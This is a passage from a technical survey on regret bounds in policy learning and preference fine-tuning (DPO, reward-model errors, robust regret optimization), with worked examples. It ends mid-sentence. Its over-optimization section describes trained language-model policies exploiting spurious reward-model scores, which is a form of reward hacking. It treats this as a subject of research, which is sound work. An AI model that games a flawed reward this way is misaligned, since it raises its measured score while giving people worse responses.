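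Opocher gives the resulting bound as a constant times (M/κ)√(v/n), where outcomes span a range of M and every treatment has a probability of at least κ. Kitagawa and Tetenov also proved that no method can do better in general. Once n is at least 16v, every method has an average regret of at least 0.03 M√(v/n) on some distribution of data.

The method only has to rank the rules in the class, not predict each person's response to treatment accurately. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, stress that regret can therefore shrink at the 1/√n rate even when individual effects are much harder to estimate. They extended the result to data with unknown treatment probabilities by combining a prediction of the outcome with a weighted correction for the prediction's errors. Their bound is of order √(vS/n), where S is the variance of the scores for the best rule in the class, so it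 depends on the typical noise instead of the most extreme outcome.

In machine learning, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) turned the error bound into a training objective in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. They studied logs that record a context, the action a system took and the reward that followed, which is close to a set of sampled responses with raw scores. In terms of rewards, the learner maximizes the estimated value minus a multiple of √(variance/n), so a policy with a high but noisy estimate can lose to one with a slightly lower but more reliable estimate.

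A small change to the three-line proof shows the advantage. Let w(θ) bound the error |Ĵ(θ) − J(θ)| at every θ, and let θ̂ maximize Ĵ(θ) − w(θ). Then J(θ̂) ≥ Ĵ(θ̂) − w(θ̂) ≥ Ĵ(θ\*) − w(θ\*) ≥ J(θ\*) − 2w(θ\*). The regret is at most twice the error bound at the best policy, however badly the data cover the rest of the class.

### Why the worst case falls so slowly

The lower bound of order √(v/n) comes from problems that are as hard as possible for the sample size. Two policies are enough to see why. Suppose their values differ by a gap Δ, and the estimate of that difference has a normal error with standard deviation 1/√n. The regret is Δ if the trainer picks the worse policy and zero otherwise. With n = 100:

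| True gap Δ | Chance of picking the worse policy | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 46% | 0.0046 |
| 0.075 | 23% | 0.0170 |
| 0.300 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

Regret is largest at a gap of about 0.75/√n, where it is about 0.17/√n, because mistakes at much smaller gaps add little regret and mistakes at much larger gaps are rare. For any fixed gap, regret eventually falls much faster than 1/√n, but the worst-case regret does not, because the worst gap shrinks as the sample grows. Athey and Wager prove their lower bound in the same way, with treatment effects that shrink like 1/√n. They point out that their upper bound is loose when the effects are not on this scale.

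### Regret near a maximum

The other argument uses the shape of J. At a maximum in the interior of Θ the slope is zero, so a small mistake in θ costs very little. Expanding J around θ\* gives

J(θ\*) − J(θ̂) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ\*),

where C is the curvature, minus the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ\*. Averaging over samples, and assuming that θ̂ is centred on θ\*, turns this into

average regret ≈ ½ trace( C · Cov(θ̂) ).

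With one parameter, the trace is the product of the curvature and the variance of θ̂. If the curvature is 0.4 and the variance is 0.02, the average regret is ½ × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.004. This regret is proportional to the variance, which for most estimators is proportional to 1/n, so a sample ten times as large would reduce it to 0.0004. A bias of 0.05 in θ̂ would add only ½ × 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0005.

The regret of 0.004 is an average over a skewed distribution. If θ̂ is roughly normal, the regret is 0.004 times the square of a standard normal variable. Half of all samples then give a regret below 0.002, and one in twenty gives a regret above 0.015.

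With several parameters, an estimator with lower total variance can have higher regret. Suppose the curvature is 0.4 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An estimator with variances of 0.02 and 0.10 in those directions has an average regret of 0.0045. An estimator with variances of 0.03 and 0.02 has much lower total variance but an average regret of 0.0061, because its variance is higher in the direction with more curvature. Lower total variance guarantees lower regret only if the variance is no higher in any direction. Ye and colleagues rely on this kind of comparison for their variance-reduced estimator.

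The 1/n rate also requires the maximum to be in the interior of the permitted range. In the three-response example of the previous section, θ\* is −1, at the edge of that range, and J has a slope of −0.42 there. An estimate of −0.9 has a regret of 0.04. Because the slope is not zero, errors of order 1/√n in θ̂ cause regret of order 1/√n.

### When the estimator settles somewhere else

Preference losses pull θ̂ towards the pseudo-true parameter θ̄, which need not maximize J. The expansion then has to start from θ̄, where the slope g of J is generally not zero:

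average regret ≈ [J(θ\*) − J(θ̄)] − gᵀ·bias(θ̂) + ½ trace( C(θ̄) · Cov(θ̂) ).

The bias is the average of θ̂ minus θ̄. In a standard estimator it shrinks like 1/n, as does the variance. Near a maximum, only the square of the bias affected regret, so it was negligible, but away from a maximum the bias affects regret at the same order as the variance. It raises regret if it moves θ̂ toward lower J and reduces regret if it moves θ̂ toward higher J.

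The curvature can also change sign, because J bends downwards around a maximum but not necessarily around θ̄. In the three-response example, J has a slope of −0.15 at DPO's θ̄ of 0.5 and bends upwards, with a curvature of −0.36. An estimator that always returned 0.5 would have a regret of 0.5414, while one that returned 0.36 or 0.64 with equal probability would have a variance of 0.02 and an average regret of 0.5378. Reducing the second estimator's variance would make it slightly worse, and a bias of 0.02 towards larger θ would cancel most of the benefit from the noise. Both effects are tiny compared with the regret of 0.54 that comes from targeting the wrong parameter.

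Ye and colleagues assume in their main proof that θ̄ maximizes J. They call this assumption restrictive and add a bias term when they drop it. They argue that this term is smaller in absolute value for their estimator. A smaller absolute value tightens an upper bound on regret, but it doesn't show which estimator leads to lower regret, because the term may be negative.

If regret counts reward alone, the problem remains even when the model is correct. In the same example with β = 2, the penalized optimum is at θ = −0.33, where expected reward has a slope of −0.42 and curves upward, so all the downward curvature in the penalized objective comes from the KL penalty. The expansion therefore works at that point for penalized regret but not for regret in reward alone.

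### Comparing bounds and comparing regrets

A method with a proven regret of at most 0.10 may still be better than one with a proven regret of at most 0.05, because their actual regrets could be 0.01 and 0.04, respectively. An upper bound depends on the method, the assumptions and how tight the proof is, and a reader can't tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

Athey and Wager note that Kitagawa and Tetenov's regret bound for learned treatment rules can exceed the best achievable regret by any factor, because it depends on the largest possible outcome when the size of the noise would suffice. If outcomes can reach 100 but their unpredictable part has a standard deviation of 1, and a coin flip decides treatment, the bound is about 100 times the best achievable regret. Athey and Wager add that their own techniques would give a smaller bound for Kitagawa and Tetenov's method.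 The method would still choose the same rules, so its regret would not change.

The paper also compares the methods on data from 19,170 people in a Californian welfare-to-work programme, using two-level decision trees. Its own method improved on random assignment by 0.098 and the older one by 0.073, on a scale based on quarterly income in thousands of dollars. This ranking agrees with the bounds, but each figure has a margin of ±0.026, about the same size as the difference between them.

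Zhou and colleagues concede that a sharper upper bound for group-based policy gradients does not imply a smaller gap. Other results can support stronger conclusions.

A lower bound on regret can help show that one method is better than another. If the worst-case regret of method A is at least 0.06 and that of method B is at most 0.05, then B is better in the worst case. Opocher calls this minimax dominance. A lower bound that covers every possible method, like the one Kitagawa and Tetenov proved, shows that no other method can improve the rate. It doesn't show which of two methods with that rate is better, since their constants may differ by a factor of ten. The worst case may also be irrelevant to the actual problem. Opocher observes that the distributions used in such proofs are often degenerate, and that the data may rule them out once collected. Matching bounds are also hard to obtain.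 Chen and colleagues report that sharp results for reinforcement learning still exist only in relatively basic settings.

Zhou and colleagues prove that n times the gap of their final policy converges in distribution to a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, where n is the number of training steps. Each squared variable has an average of 1, so the average gap is roughly the sum of the weights divided by n. If one algorithm's weights are all smaller than another's, its gap is smaller too once n is large enough, but the theorem doesn't give a threshold for n. The theorem also requires J to rise towards the set of best parameters from everywhere in Θ, with a slope that increases with distance from that set, which is hard to check for a language model.

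Even an exact average doesn't show how much regret varies between samples. Suppose one method has a regret of 0.02 on every sample, while another has zero regret on 98% of samples and a regret of 1 on the rest. Both average 0.02, but a developer who trains once might strongly prefer the first. Barnhard and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the variance of the learned policy's value. With a penalty weight of 1, the first method scores 0.02 and the second about 0.04.

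### Why complexity says little about a large transformer

*Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) notes that the VC dimension applies only to choices between two actions. For more actions, it uses covering numbers, which count how many policies it takes to come close to every policy in the class. But a language model has so many possible responses that even at 24 tokens some must have a probability below 10⁻¹¹². Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound includes the factor 1/κ, where κ is a lower bound on the probability of every action, so here the factor would exceed 10¹¹² and make the bound useless.

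Suppose the definition carried over and v were about the number of parameters, as it is for linear rules. For the style experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, with 774 million parameters and 5,000 comparisons, √(v/n) would be about 390, although regret can't exceed 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The tuning still worked well. The lower bound doesn't apply, because it requires n to be at least 16v, or about 12 billion comparisons. Athey and Wager require v to stay below √n, which would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. Freezing most of the network reduces v, but with a million trainable parameters, √(v/n) would still be about 14.

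These measures are uninformative because they describe everything the class could do on worst-case data. Real prompts are not the worst case, and fine-tuning usually explores only a small region around π_ref. The VC dimension is the same whether training starts from random weights or a capable reference policy, and whether it runs for ten steps or a million. Athey and Wager acknowledge that bounds based on such measures may be loose for any particular data distribution, and they know of no general way to exploit this.

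The curvature argument avoids the VC dimension but also works poorly for large models. In Ye and colleagues' version, the neglected terms scale as (d/n)^(3/2) for d parameters and n labels, so they are small only when labels far outnumber parameters. The proof also requires the training loss to have a single well-defined minimum, which a network with many redundant parameters lacks.

Testing a trained policy on fresh prompts estimates its value, J(θ̂), but not its regret, and requires no complexity measure. If the true reward is observable, as in a simulation, 10,000 new prompts are enough to estimate J(θ̂) to within about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the size of the model.

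## What errors in the reward model add

Suppose a reward model r̂ supplies all the preference labels. As the number of labels grows, the learned policy can approach the one that r̂ scores highest, which may not be the one with the highest true value. Let Ĵ(θ) be the average score that r̂ gives to responses from π_θ, and let d(θ) = Ĵ(θ) − J(θ) be the amount by which it overstates their value. Then

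J(θ\*) − J(θ̂) = [Ĵ(θ\*) − Ĵ(θ̂)] + [d(θ̂) − d(θ\*)].

The first bracket is at most the modelled regret, meaning the highest Ĵ in the class minus Ĵ(θ̂). The second is at most 2ε, where ε is the largest value of |d(θ)| over the class. This gives

true in-class regret ≤ modelled regret + 2ε.

The bound has the same form as the one for estimated values in the previous section, but the error here doesn't come from sampling, so more labels from the same reward model can reduce the modelled regret without changing ε.

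Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels from the second bracket. We can therefore subtract any function of the prompt from r̂ before measuring ε, which may tighten the bound. Multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change which policy scores highest unless there is a KL penalty, in which case doubling the scores has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

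### The size of an error and its cost

In the three-response class, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the best parameter is θ = −1. The table shows the results of maximizing Ĵ exactly with four different reward models, so the modelled regret is zero in each case.

| Scores of the three responses | Pairs in the right order | θ selected | Bound, 2ε | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.2, 0 | 3 of 3 | −1 | 1.06 | 0 |
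| 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | −1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1.51, 1.5, 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 |

The first reward model underrates the second response by 0.8, but θ = −1 still has the highest modelled value, so the error adds no regret. The scores 1.51, 1.5 and 0 have the smallest ε of the four, yet they add regret almost equal to the bound because they reverse the one comparison that determines the choice of θ.

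Developers often judge reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs that they rank correctly. The second and third rows have the same accuracy but very different regret. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found, on a standard benchmark, that accuracy was related to regret but that regret varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a newer benchmark even correlated negatively with how much each reward model improved the language models trained on it.

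Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly if its scores lie close together. For example, scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0 rank every pair correctly, but the slope of Ĵ is a thousandth of the slope of J. The uniform policy has a modelled regret of 0.0004 and a true regret of 0.42.

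A stricter way to compare reward functions is by how they rank all policies. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that bound worst-case regret from above and below and equal zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. By that standard the scores 1, 1.2 and 0 are wrong. A policy that always gives the first response ranks above one that gives the second 60% of the time and the third otherwise under these scores, but below it under the true rewards. However, the three-response class contains neither policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the same distances, concedes that its definition of regret is quite strong and that weaker guarantees might permit more lenient definitions.

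### Random labels and higher-score labels

A logistic fit, whether of a second reward model or of a policy by DPO, gives very different results when labels are drawn at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities than when they always favour the higher-scored response. If the first response in a pair wins a share p of its labels, the loss for that pair is lowest when the fitted difference in rewards is log(p/(1 − p)). This difference is finite only if the lower-scored response wins some of the labels.

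| Difference in scores | Chance of an upset in a random draw | Draws per upset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 2 |
| 1 | 27% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

With enough random draws, the fitted difference approaches the difference in scores, but the number of draws needed grows exponentially with that difference. If the label always favors the higher-scoring response, p is 1 and every increase in the fitted difference lowers the loss. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that only an infinite difference in reward matches labels treated as certain, both in reward models and in DPO.

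Random draws don't prevent this if each pair gets only one label, because the winner has then won every comparison of that pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse DPO on pairs that share no responses, with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the fitted differences go to infinity for any β. A larger β slows this growth but doesn't change the limit. To minimise the loss, a policy only needs to give the losing responses probability zero and the winning ones some probability, however small. It can therefore come arbitrarily close to the minimum while giving nearly all its probability to responses that don't appear in the data.

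A language model shares its parameters across responses, so an upset in one pair can limit the fitted difference in similar pairs. Labels that always favor the higher-scoring response contain no upsets to limit the differences. If some parameter setting ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up its fitted rewards keeps lowering the loss, so the final scale depends on when training stops. The scale affects the policy learned under a KL penalty. In the earlier example with a plain and a helpful response, the helpful response had probability 0.40 with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1. A fitted difference of 4 would raise that probability to 0.93.

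Higher-score labels do preserve the order of the responses, which is enough to find the best one. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) compared these labels with randomly drawn ones on 300,000 pairs scored by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The two kinds of label differed in 33.6% of pairs. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 labels of either kind and used them to pick the best of many sampled responses. With both kinds, the highest reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels.

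Someone who has the reward model's scores doesn't need to draw winners. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the preference probability itself as the label, which amounts to averaging infinitely many draws. Fisch and colleagues use squared error to fit DPO's implicit reward differences directly to the differences in scores. Both methods remove the noise from the draws but reproduce the reward model's errors.

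### DPO with rating gaps

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the preference labels and add the difference in ratings between the two responses. Write Δ_r̂ for this rating gap, winner minus loser, and βΔ_θ for the difference in implicit reward that appears in the DPO loss. Their first estimator, RDPO, minimizes the sum over pairs of

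−log σ( βΔ_θ − (β/β₁)Δ_r̂ ).

To derive it, they add (β/β₁)r̂ to the reward in the penalized objective, write down the optimal policy for the combined reward, and solve for the part of that reward that the ratings don't explain. The preference labels then only have to account for that part. A small β₁ means high trust in the ratings.

The second estimator, ML-RDPO, assumes that each rating gap equals the true reward difference plus normal noise with variance V, independent of the preference label once the prompt and responses are fixed. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss

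−log σ(βΔ_θ) + (Δ_r̂ − βΔ_θ)² / (2V).

The squared term keeps the implicit difference finite. For a single pair with a rating gap of 1 and a label that always favours the same response, plain DPO pushes the implicit difference to infinity, while ML-RDPO settles at 1.23 if V = 1 and at 1.003 if V = 0.01. The excess over the rating gap is always less than V. RDPO has no such term, so a one-sided label pushes its fitted difference to infinity too. The theory for RDPO therefore covers only policies for which the expression inside σ stays within ±R, where R is the largest possible reward. In the experiments, adding a penalty that encourages this restriction also improved results for two of the three models.

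The bounds concern penalized regret and assume that the class contains the exact penalized optimum for every reward function between 0 and R. The approximation gap is then zero, so the theorems don't apply to a class that is too small. They also assume that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same policy. If C measures how badly that policy covers the others in the class, N is the number of pairs and L is the logarithm of the number of policies divided by the permitted failure probability, the bounds are, up to constants and minor factors:

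| Method | Bound on penalized regret |
|---|---|
| DPO | √(C · R²e^(4R) · L/N) |
| RDPO | the smaller of the DPO bound and √(C · E) |
| ML-RDPO | √(C · min(R²e^R, R² + V) · L/N) |

Here E is the mean squared error of the rating gaps. The exponential factors arise because the lower-reward response is rarely preferred when the difference in reward is large. Ratings avoid these factors because they give the difference directly. With R = 5 and V = 1, the first term in the minimum for ML-RDPO is about 3,700 and the second is 26, so using the ratings reduces the bound by a factor of about 12. Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that no method that learns only from a fixed set of preference labels can avoid the exponential factor.

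The table alone is not enough to compare RDPO with DPO. The RDPO theorem requires a β₁ that depends on E, which a trainer can't compute without the true reward. It also measures regret with a KL weight of ββ₁/(β + β₁) instead of β. If the ratings are exact, RDPO counts the same reward twice, once from the labels and once from the ratings, which has the same effect as a weaker penalty. The experiments set both β and β₁ to 0.1, which corresponds to a weight of 0.05. DPO ran with β = 0.1, so some of RDPO's advantage could come from its greater freedom to move away from the reference policy.

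ML-RDPO keeps the weight β, but its theorem assumes that the ratings are right on average for every pair. A reward model that systematically overrates long answers violates this assumption. The estimator then fits the bias as if it were signal, and a larger sample won't remove it. The RDPO bound does allow for systematic errors, since they count towards E.

Viano and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a public dataset rated by GPT-4. Another model judged their responses against GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, ML-RDPO in two, and an older method that also uses ratings in one. When the researchers swapped the ratings of the winner and loser in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO deteriorated quickly with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly at all with β₁ = 1/10. ML-RDPO beat DPO even when only half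 the pairs had ratings. Win rates compare the values of the policies, so they support the ranking of the methods on these tasks but don't test the exponential factor.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when further training raises the modelled value but lowers the true value. The policy is still moving towards the parameter that maximizes the modelled value, but it has already passed the point on its path where the true value is highest.

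*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the worst response has the highest reward. The exponential formula then gives the best policy for each KL weight:

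| KL weight β | Probability of the worst response | Modelled value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the gain comes from replacing the second response with the first, which is better under both the reward model and the true reward. Once the policy rarely produces the second response, it can raise the modelled value further only by replacing the first response with the third. At β = 0.02, the modelled regret is 0.01, while the true regret is 0.43.

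The reward model looks reliable on responses from the reference policy because the response it overrates is so rare there. More generally, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the best responses lower the true value most. They assume that the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and that the reward model only rearranges these scores among the responses. The KL divergence of the penalized optimum then depends on β alone, so different errors can be compared at the same divergence. With β = 0.1, a perfect reward model gives a true value of 0.90. By their formula, reversing the order of the worse half of responses leaves it at 0.90, but reversing the better half lowers it to 0.60. When the better half is reversed, the true value rises from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.63 as β falls, then returns to 0.50.

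Measurements on language models usually replace the unobservable true reward with a "gold" reward from a stronger reward model. Gao and colleagues (2023), as cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. To find out how the peak depends on the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues treat the responses as having independent normal rewards with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others. Choosing the best of 2M such responses gains at most s√(2 log(1 + 2M)) over the average. A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to s√(2K). Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like log M, since a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimization.

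Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises the first limit only from 3.8s to 5.2s. The measured peaks fit the predicted shape closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest reward model and higher-score labels, but plain log M fitted almost equally well for that reward model. They also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer who has only the reward model can't do. In the theory, a label gives the trainer information only about the two responses compared, whereas a real reward model also generalizes to similar ones.

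The proof shows one case where over-optimization doesn't occur. If each score equals the average true reward given the labels, then the modelled and true values of any policy chosen from those labels agree on average. Scores from a logistic fit may not have this property, especially where data are scarce.

Agreement between the reward model and better judgements can also decline as the policy changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), agreement with expert judgements fell during reinforcement learning, and tended to fall faster for reward models that were easier to over-optimize. Collecting new labels helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank each time the reward model was retrained, although the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Researchers have also observed over-optimization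 in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Minimizing regret over plausible rewards

A trainer who doubts the reward model can prepare for a whole set of plausible reward functions. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the policy whose value is highest under the worst reward function in the set. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose minimizing worst-case regret instead, a method they abbreviate as DRRO:

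minimize over π the maximum over plausible r of [ max_π′ J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ].

For each reward function r, regret compares the learned policy with the best policy under that same r. A reward function that gives every response a lower reward therefore lowers the worst-case value, but it doesn't necessarily raise regret.

They start from probability distributions over reward functions and prove that only the average reward matters. In the version they implement, a reward function is plausible if, for each prompt, its absolute differences from r̂ add up to at most δ. If the policy may be any distribution, each prompt becomes a separate problem, and the worst-case regret has a closed form:

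δ + max_i (r̂_i − δπ_i) − Σ_i π_i r̂_i.

The worst case adds all of δ to the response with the highest r̂_i − δπ_i, which has a high score but too little probability. The best policy therefore gives some probability to responses that score close to the top one and none to those far below it. As δ grows, more responses receive probability and the policy approaches uniform.

For scores of 1, 2 and 0 with δ = 2, the three approaches give these policies:

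| Method | Probabilities | Value if r̂ is right | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the score | 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DRRO | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| DRO | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

DRO splits the probability equally because its penalty depends only on the largest probability, whichever response has it. The equal split protects against a fall in the reward of the second response. But if that reward rises by 2, the DRO policy misses half of the gain.

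Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO has at least as high a true value as DRO with the same δ whenever r̂ ranks all responses correctly. This is a weak test of robustness, since maximizing the score would then be optimal. If the true rewards of the top two responses in the example are swapped, DRO has a value of 1.50 and DRRO 1.25. The paper's regret bound for DRO depends on how well the reward model's training data cover the best policy, while its bound for DRRO depends on how well they cover the differences between the best policy and its plausible rivals. The second quantity is smaller when those policies largely overlap, but it can be larger when they don't.

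Other methods measure value relative to a fixed policy. Fisch and colleagues maximize the worst-case improvement over a set of reward models, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give the policy a low score relative to a reference policy. Shifting all rewards by the same amount doesn't affect these comparisons either, but they don't measure regret because they use the same benchmark policy for every plausible reward.

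A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical version of DRRO uses a smoothed version of the maximum, which adds a bonus to the reward of each sampled response. The bonus grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The method otherwise follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a reward model that agreed with the gold one on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest average gold reward during training, relative to the starting policy, and the modelled reward at the same point.

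| Method | Peak gold reward | Modelled reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| DRRO without smoothing | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The results favour regret over worst-case value as the target, at least for this small model. The advantage over ordinary GRPO is smaller and depends on the implementation, since the version without smoothing did worse than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the other settings. A developer with such a model could train the policy on it directly, and one who doesn't have it would have to choose δ without knowing how wrong the reward model is.

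## What direct preference optimization converges to when the class is too small

Suppose that labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities under the true reward, and that the trainer can collect any number of them. This removes sampling noise and reward-model errors, but DPO can still converge to a poor policy if no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which policy it converges to. The three-response class in the earlier sections comes from their paper.

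### DPO as a weighted projection

Let R be the set of implicit rewards β log(π_θ/π_ref) for all permitted θ. A reward function assigns a separate number to each prompt-response pair, but R has at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters, so the true reward r\* usually lies outside R.

For responses i and j, let n_ij be the number of times the data compare them, p_ij the true probability that i wins, and q_ij(θ) the probability that the implicit reward of π_θ predicts. The expected DPO loss on one comparison is

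−p_ij log q_ij − (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij),

which equals the entropy of p_ij plus KL(p_ij ‖ q_ij), the divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities. The entropy doesn't depend on θ. With unlimited data, DPO therefore converges to the θ̄ that minimizes

Σ n_ij KL( p_ij ‖ q_ij(θ) ).

Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted projection of r\* onto R. The result is the member of R whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to those of r\*, with each pair weighted by its share of the data. With more than one prompt, the sum also runs over prompts.

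In the three-response class with β = 2 and a uniform reference policy, the implicit rewards are 2θ, −2θ and 0, up to a constant. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Matching the reward difference between responses 1 and 3 requires 2θ = 1, so θ = 0.5. For responses 1 and 2 it requires 4θ = −1, so θ = −0.25, and for responses 2 and 3 it requires −2θ = 2, so θ = −1. No θ matches all three differences. If the data contain only one pair, DPO matches that pair's difference exactly. Otherwise it converges to a compromise between the pairs.

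| Pairs in the data | θ̄ | Value | Regret | Regret with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 1.09 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −1 | 1.42 | 0 | 0.17 |
| All three equally often | −0.21 | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.007 |

The best dataset depends on the definition of regret. If only reward counts, the trainer should compare 2 with 3. If the KL penalty counts too, the best parameter is about −0.33 and comparing 1 with 2 is almost ideal.

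The training loss doesn't show when the fitted policy is worse than the reference policy. With only one pair in the data, the fitted policy predicts every label probability perfectly, even at θ = 0.5, where its value is below the reference policy's 1.00. The loss on held-out comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show this either.

The projection always finds the right policy if r\* is in R, up to a constant for each prompt, and the comparisons connect all the responses to each prompt. In that case, only the penalized optimum π\* makes the sum zero. If r\* is outside R, the projection reaches the best parameter only with the right mixture of pairs. In the example, about 1.8 comparisons of 1 and 2 for every comparison of 2 and 3 would give θ̄ = −0.33, the best parameter under the penalty. A trainer would have to know the true reward to calculate that ratio.

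### Pair counts that make the policy worse

Comparing the slopes of the loss terms at θ = 0 shows when DPO moves in the wrong direction. In the three-response class, θ̄ is positive, and the value falls below that of the reference policy, whenever

n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃.

The condition doesn't depend on β, which only affects how far the policy moves. Gopalan and colleagues tested DPO at β = 1 with 5 comparisons of pair 1–2, 5 of pair 2–3 and 50 of pair 1–3. DPO returned θ = 0.40. The probability of the best response fell from 33% to 21%, that of the second-best rose to 47%, and the value dropped to 0.90. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO returned θ = −0.43 and the value rose to 1.17. With β = 2, each θ would be half as large.

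The reference policy gives every response a probability of a third, so poor coverage isn't the cause. But the example needs an unusual source of pairs. The paper's general set-up draws both responses from the reference policy, which here would produce the three pairs equally often and avoid the failure. Skewed counts are more likely when a dataset combines responses from several models or when someone selects the pairs.

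### Two-stage training as a natural-gradient step

Suppose that a separate reward model has learned r\* exactly. The second stage maximizes the penalized value over the class, so it reaches the best parameter under the penalty, and how often the data compared each pair no longer affects the result. The trained policy also can't have a lower value than the reference policy. The reference policy has no penalty, so the trained policy's expected reward must exceed the reference's by at least the trained policy's penalty.

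For large β the policy stays close to the reference parameter θ₀, and Gopalan and colleagues approximate the penalized value by

J(θ₀) + gᵀ(θ − θ₀) − (β/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀).

Here g is the gradient of expected reward at θ₀. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ssᵀ over responses from the reference policy, where s is the gradient of a response's log-probability. It measures how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. If F is invertible, the maximum is at

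θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ g.

This is a natural-gradient step, which measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. In the three-response class, g is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so the step leads to −0.5/β. For β = 10 this is −0.050, and the exact optimum is −0.053. For β = 2 the step gives −0.25 and the optimum is −0.33, and for β = 1 they are −0.50 and almost −1, so the approximation becomes poor as the penalty weakens.

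An identity in Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, makes the second stage directly comparable with DPO. The gradient of the penalized value equals the gradient of

−(1/4β) E[ (true reward difference − implicit reward difference)² ],

where both responses come from the current policy and the differentiation ignores the effect of θ on the sampling. The second stage therefore also fits reward differences. It uses squared error instead of the logistic loss, and it weights each pair by how often the tuned policy would produce it instead of how often it appears in the data. At θ = −0.33, 45% of the pairs of different responses would be 2 and 3, 32% would be 1 and 2, and 23% would be 1 and 3. A least-squares fit with those weights returns −0.33 again.

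With equal weights, as under the uniform reference policy, least squares gives −0.25, which is the natural-gradient step. DPO's logistic loss gives −0.21 on the same pairs. The two methods therefore nearly agree when the pairs come from the reference policy, the reward differences are small enough that the logistic curve is almost straight, and β is large.

### AuxDPO's extra variables

The natural-gradient step depends on the reward only through g, so many reward functions give the same step. Adding a function δ to the reward leaves g unchanged if the average of δ(y)s(y) over the reference policy is zero. In the three-response class, this holds for any δ that adds the same amount to responses 1 and 2. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) equal the implicit rewards at θ = −0.25, (−0.5, 0.5, 0), plus δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0).

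Gopalan and colleagues use this freedom in a modified loss, AuxDPO. It adds an auxiliary variable δ to each response's implicit reward and fits δ together with θ:

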